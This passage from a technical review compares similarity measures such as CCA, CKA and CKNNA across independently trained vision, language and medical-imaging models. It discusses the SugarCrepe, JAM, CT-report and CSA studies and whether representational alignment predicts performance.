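The correction may also make real growth harder to see in the widest models, because their chance levels are the highest and leave the least room between the threshold and a perfect score. Repeating the comparison with many more than 1,024 inputs would lower the chance levels and test more directly whether the overall geometry of large models converges.

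## Comparisons between independently trained vision and language models

Fitted and fixed scores are easiest to compare when they come from the same models and inputs. Yoon and colleagues compared them this way using vision models trained only on images, including Meta's DINOv2, and language models trained only on text, including Google's Gemma2. They kept every model frozen and recorded one vector from the vision model for each photograph and one from the language model's second-to-last layer for its caption. Matching rows of the two activation matrices therefore represent a photograph and its caption.

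### Matching, altered and unrelated captions

The photographs and captions come from *SugarCrepe* (2023), a test of whether models notice small errors in descriptions. *SugarCrepe* took correct captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, used ChatGPT to change one thing in each, and checked by hand that the new caption was wrong. Some changes replace an item (a man stands at a laptop instead of sitting), some swap two items (an elephant looks at a woman instead of the reverse), and some add one (a toy robot appears alongside a teddy bear and a stuffed fish). The final set has 7,512 wrong captions.

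Yoon and colleagues paired the photographs first with the correct captions and then with the altered ones. For unrelated data, they used white noise in place of the photographs or text from *The Great Gatsby* in place of the captions. These are the scores for Gemma2 and DINOv2 on the replacement task.

| Measure | Correct captions | Altered captions | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, largest correlation, 50 components | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
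| SVCCA, mean of 10 correlations | 0.432 | 0.403 | 0.100 |
| CKA | 0.286 | 0.293 | 0.020 |
| CKNNA, 10 neighbours | 0.209 | 0.194 | 0.006 |

All four measures separate captions from unrelated data, so the vision and language models share some structure. The values in different rows are not comparable, because the CCA figure is a maximum and the SVCCA figure is an average. For example, the correlations 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 have a maximum of 0.9 and a mean of 0.43, so the first two rows could describe much the same relation.

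We would expect a gap like the one between 0.94 and CKA's 0.286 if the models share some signals but those signals account for different amounts of variance in each model. However, part of the gap arises because 0.94 is a maximum and 0.286 is an overall score.

The 0.48 for unrelated data is about what chance alone would give with 800 inputs, according to Wachter's formula for the largest correlation between two unrelated sets of 50 components. This calculation is not from Yoon and colleagues, who do not state the sample size of these tests. A sample of about 800 is plausible, since SugarCrepe has 788 captions with a replaced attribute, which would give 0.49. All 3,846 replacement captions would give only 0.23.

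The SVCCA baseline is also consistent with 788 inputs, since ten unrelated components would have a mean correlation of about 0.095 at that sample size, close to the reported 0.100. The swap task's baselines are less consistent with each other, because the SVCCA baselines imply fewer than 500 inputs and the CCA baselines imply about 750 or more.

Chance contributes much less to the 0.94. A true correlation of about 0.93 would appear as 0.94 at this sample size, according to the formulas for related data in the previous section.

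### Why a wrong detail barely changes the scores

Yoon and colleagues tested four pairs of models on three tasks, for a total of twelve comparisons between correct and altered captions. Altering the captions hardly affected any of the scores. A useful error detector would score the correct captions higher in every comparison.

| Measure | Correct captions higher | Tied | Altered captions higher |
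|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, largest correlation | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| CKA | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| CKNNA | 8 | 1 | 3 |

This is because each score measures whether the differences between hundreds of scenes are similar in the two models. Changing one word in a caption about a kitchen still leaves it far from a caption about a beach, so the overall pattern remains.

Suppose that an image representation contains a scene signal with variance 1 and a detail signal with variance 0.05, and that the correct captions contain both. If altered captions keep the scene signal but replace the detail signal with an unrelated one, the largest canonical correlation stays at 1 and linear CKA falls only from 1 to 0.9975. The mean of the two canonical correlations falls from 1 to 0.5, but a PCA step that discards weak directions would hide this drop. Real captions differ in many kinds of detail, which spreads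 the change over many weak directions.

The fitted measures miss the error because their fitting can select the scene signal, and CKA misses it because the scene signal accounts for most of the variance. The distinction between best-case and inherent alignment therefore does not explain this failure. Yoon and colleagues similarly interpret the result as real similarity at a coarse level, with finer details that the measures cannot resolve.

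CKNNA did slightly better, which makes sense because it compares only near neighbours. Its score fell by up to 0.036 when the captions were wrong and never rose by more than 0.005. SVCCA's changes were as large but less consistent, from a fall of 0.043 to a rise of 0.049. Even CKNNA showed no real difference on the task that adds items, and the tables include no estimate of sampling error.

### What training could recover

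Yoon and colleagues then trained an alignment using the Joint Autoencoder Modulator (JAM), which attaches a small autoencoder to each frozen model. Each autoencoder learns to compress its model's vectors into a code of 256 numbers and reconstruct them from it. A second objective draws an image's code towards the code of its correct caption. A further term first groups the correct and altered captions together, away from captions of other scenes, and then separates the correct one from the altered one.

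The test is to pick an image's correct caption over an altered one, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. CLIP, included for comparison, was trained on images and captions together. The first three rows use Gemma2 and DINOv2.

| Method | Replace | Add | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAM, trained without altered captions | 65.1 | 58.3 | 57.4 |
| Linear projection, trained with altered captions | 86.0 | 91.9 | 63.3 |
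| JAM, trained with altered captions | 88.0 | 95.7 | 80.2 |
| Pretrained CLIP | 81.1 | 77.6 | 64.7 |

Training the models to agree on whole scenes was not enough (first row). Training against the altered captions gave much better results, which suggests that the frozen vectors already contained many of the relevant details. A linear map recovered most of these details on the replacement task but few on the swap task.

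These accuracies may overstate how much the method uses the images. The altered captions in training come from the same source as those in the test, so a model could learn to recognise ChatGPT's edits from the text alone. This is a particular worry on the add task, where the wrong caption contains an extra item and is usually longer. The SugarCrepe researchers removed examples that two text-only models could exploit, but a classifier trained on the remaining captions might find other cues. Yoon and colleagues compare JAM with several alternatives but do not include a caption-only baseline.

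Results on a second test, Winoground, are somewhat reassuring because recognising the style of a wrong caption would not help there. Winoground uses pairs of images whose captions contain the same words in a different order, so each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other. JAM with Gemma2 and DINOv2 scored 58.8 percent, compared with 32.8 percent for pretrained CLIP.

### A strong correlation with little variance

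Medical scans are a clearer example of representations that can be aligned well but do not match as they stand. *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared chest CT scans with radiologists' reports on them, reducing the outputs of a frozen scan encoder and a frozen language model to 64 components each. Over 2,025 patients, the two largest canonical correlations were 0.87 and 0.73, well above the 0.35 expected by chance for the largest.

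They then tried to match scans to reports without using the known pairs, by looking for the rotation that makes the two clouds of points overlap best. They scored each attempt by the share of candidates that lay closer than the true match, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. All 56 combinations of scan encoder and text model scored between 0.440 and 0.536. The same procedure scored 0.012 on COCO photographs and captions.

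The shared directions held only 8 percent of the variance in the scan features and 7 percent in the report features. The average squared distance between two inputs is twice the total variance, so these directions contributed about 8 percent of the average squared distance between two scans, however well they correlated with the reports.

To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues multiplied the shared directions by eight and left the rest unchanged. If a layer starts with 8 percent of its variance in those directions, this raises the share to about 85 percent. The canonical correlations stayed essentially the same, because such scaling does not affect CCA, but matching without pairs now worked on all four data sets where it had failed. Shrinking the shared directions to a quarter of their size on COCO broke the alignment. These results reproduce the difference between layers C and D in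 trained models.

The rescaling does not remove the need for pairs, since Sun and colleagues used paired data to find the shared directions. Even with the rescaling, the matching procedure sometimes returned a mirror image of the right map, because covariances cannot distinguish a direction from its reverse. Real features are skewed, with a longer tail on one side, and Sun and colleagues used this asymmetry to correct the signs on the scans and on chest X-rays.

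With paired data, CCA can find the shared directions directly, given enough pairs. If each side has d components, a direction with squared canonical correlation r stands out from chance once the number of pairs exceeds

n* = d(1 + 1/r).

This is the detection threshold from the previous section, solved for the number of pairs. With 64 components, detecting a correlation of 0.87 takes about 150 pairs, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 775. The theory assumes idealised random data, but on CT features it predicted the squared sample correlations with a median error of 0.016.

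### Fitted projections as tools

Anyone connecting two models will apply a map anyway, so the best agreement a map can reach is the relevant measure, provided that agreement holds on new inputs. Sun and colleagues tested this by fitting a penalised linear regression from scan features to report features. They trained a classifier to recognise medical findings from report text alone and applied it to the mapped scan features. They measured the probability that a scan with a finding ranks above a scan without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

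| Method | Pairs of scan and report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching without pairs | 0 | 0.478 |
| Linear regression | 200 | 0.754 |
| Linear regression | 1,600 | 0.809 |
| Linear regression | 5,994 | 0.824 |
| Earlier method with a CCA-based map | 1,600 | 0.790 |
| CT-CLIP, trained end to end | about 20,000 patients | 0.733 |

With 200 pairs, a linear map between two frozen models did better than a model trained for the purpose on about a hundred times as many patients. The CCA-based map also did well, but it trailed plain regression at every number of pairs tested, by 0.042 with 100 pairs and 0.019 with 1,600. CCA maximises correlation, which does not necessarily give the best predictions of the report features that the classifier uses.

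CCA's projections can also turn a separate image encoder and text encoder into something like CLIP. Li, Chinchali and Topcu (2024), in *CSA*, fit CCA on paired images and captions and keep the s directions with the highest correlations. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of a new image and a new caption on the i-th pair of canonical variables, their similarity is

S = (ρ₁a₁b₁ + … + ρₛaₛbₛ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

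where ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the two lists. The canonical correlations, which SVCCA would average into a score, serve here as weights. With too few directions, the method cannot tell one image from another, and with too many it includes directions that correlate mainly through noise. It outperformed CLIP on classifying ImageNet photographs and detecting misleading news captions, with 50,000 times fewer image–text pairs. That figure does not count the data that trained the two encoders.

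Linear maps also connect language models with one another. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana fitted SVCCA on 10,000 texts and tested the projections on 2,000 others, using shuffled embeddings from one model as a control. Correlations between embedding models on the held-out texts were consistently high. Classifiers built for one model kept most of their accuracy on embeddings mapped from another, as the previous section described.

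They then ran a harder test, passing one chat model's final activations through a linear map into another model's output layer, which chooses the words. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 70 percent alone and 68 percent through the output layer of Meta's Llama3-8B. Llama scored 58 percent alone and 48 percent through Qwen's output layer. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of generated text correlated at 0.898 with how often the two models split text into the same tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Some of this compatibility may therefore come from a similar output format rather than similar internal computation.

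Maps between the models' middle layers scored 0 percent, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. The test does not quite establish this, because it sent mapped middle-layer activations directly to an output layer built for final-layer activations. Even a perfect map might have failed under those conditions.

In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) use CCA to select features within a single image model. They run CCA between two vision transformers, replace one model's features with its canonical variables, and train a linear classifier on the result. They argue that features on which two models agree are more likely to be useful than features that merely vary a lot.

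| Features of the base-size model | Number | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 768 | 68.6% |
| Principal components | 384 | 68.4% |
| Canonical variables shared with a small model | 384 | 73.1% |
| Canonical variables shared with a tiny model | 192 | 69.9% |
| All canonical variables, with a large model as partner | 768 | 74.7% |

The last row suggests that much of the gain comes from whitening. When the partner is at least as wide, CCA keeps every direction, so the canonical variables are a whitened and rotated copy of the original features, and the partner adds no information. Lewis and colleagues still found that accuracy rose, by almost the same amount with each partner. The tiny model went from 34.2 percent to 44.7, 44.8 and 44.8 percent with three partners. Whitening helps gradient descent learn along low-variance directions, and each classifier trained for a fixed 100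 passes through the data.

Keeping only the 384 shared directions scores 1.6 points lower than keeping all the whitened features, which is a good result for half as many dimensions. To show that choosing directions by agreement works better than choosing them by variance, the study would need to compare CCA with principal components that have also been rescaled to equal variance.

On Caltech-101, an image collection whose classes differ greatly in size, CCA reduced accuracy from 86.3 to 55.2 percent, while PCA raised it to 91.6. Lewis and colleagues think the largest classes dominated the covariances used for whitening, and accuracy did fall steadily as they made the training classes more unequal in size.

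### Differences that may persist with scale

Gideoni and colleagues argue that vision and language representations will stay different however large the models become, because pictures and sentences carry different information. In one COCO example, two city scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96 in a vision model, but their captions had a similarity of only 0.44. In another, the captions of two bird photographs had a similarity of 0.97, while the images had a similarity of −0.06. Over the whole data set, the typical gap between image similarity and caption similarity was 3.3 times the gap between similarities from two text models. The gap was 1.3 times that baseline for two vision models and 2.9 times for CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained to align with each other.

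Two representations with different similarities cannot be related by a rotation, but they may still be related by a general linear map. Gideoni and colleagues therefore also compared analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. If an exact linear map connects two representations, an analogy that holds exactly in the first must also hold in the second. They collected photographs for 746 concepts, which gave 15,455 analogies. The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75 percent of the time for every text model and less than 45 percent of the time for every vision model.

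The analogy result is weaker evidence against a linear map than it seems, because real analogies hold only approximately. As the previous section explained, a linear map from a model with 768 dimensions can also fit all 746 concepts exactly, whatever the other model computes, because there are more dimensions than concepts. Such a map would give no information about new concepts, so testing a map on concepts that were not used to fit it is more relevant.

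Gideoni and colleagues connected a frozen image classifier to the language model GPT-2 through a trained adapter, and left a few concepts out of the paired training data. The classifier could recognise these concepts and GPT-2 could use the words for them, but the combined system named them in 1.2 percent of test images, compared with 84.0 percent when the paired data included them. A much larger system with 7 billion parameters scored 21.5 percent without the concepts in the paired data and 87.3 percent with them.

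These failures can occur even when the largest canonical correlation is 0.94, because that requires only one shared signal, perhaps as broad as whether a scene is indoors. The map can name an umbrella that was missing from the training pairs only if it is also accurate along the directions that distinguish umbrellas from other objects.

### Whether higher alignment means better performance

Gideoni and colleagues also looked for a link between alignment and performance in 37 vision-language models that shared the LLaVA design but used vision components with different pre-training. Models whose vision and language components agreed more on nearest neighbours tended to do better on four benchmarks of known weaknesses, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two benchmarks that depend more on reasoning, the correlation was close to zero, so better vision components in general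 are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The evidence is only correlational, and Gideoni and colleagues note that they have not shown that repairing the misalignment would reduce the failures.

The result may also depend on the measure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that the original evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis linked performance to neighbour overlap, and that the trend for CKA was very weak. This fits the recalibrated results in the previous section.

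They explain the difference by supposing that each model represents an input as a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" or "striped". Two models may represent an input with the same attributes but at different strengths. Inputs that share many attributes will then be neighbours in both models, even though the overall distances differ. As evidence, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The sparse features of different models were often more alike than the original activations.

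Bangachev and colleagues propose another reason why wider models have higher CKA scores. A wider space has more room for nearly perpendicular features, so unrelated attributes interfere less with the similarities between inputs. They found that dictionary features were closer to perpendicular in wider models. This effect could operate alongside the chance effect, so some of the rise in CKA with width may be real.

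The most direct evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who controlled the amount of alignment during training. They added a term to the training objective, weighted by a strength λ, that rewards two encoders for giving matching representations to paired inputs. In their artificial data, the two inputs shared some features and each had some of its own, and the correct label depended on a chosen number of the shared features.

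| Features shared by both inputs that determine the label | Accuracy as λ rose from 0 to 2 | CKA, SVCCA and neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | Fell steadily | Rose |
| 4 | Rose until λ was about 0.4 to 0.6, then fell | Rose |
| 6 or 8 | Rose, then levelled off | Rose |

Real data gave similar but less regular results. In a task pairing pictures of digits with audio, almost all the useful information was in the pictures. Stronger alignment slightly improved the audio encoder and slightly harmed the image encoder, which recovered a little at high λ. In a sentiment task, the text encoder did best at a λ of about 0.75. In sarcasm detection from video and sound, alignment raised the video encoder's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.62 and the audio encoder's from 0.58 to 0.66.

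SVCCA, a fitted score, and CKA, a fixed one, were equally poor guides to the best alignment strength, λ. If Fang and colleagues had chosen λ by the highest SVCCA or CKA, they would have picked the strongest alignment for every artificial data set, including those where it gave the lowest accuracy.
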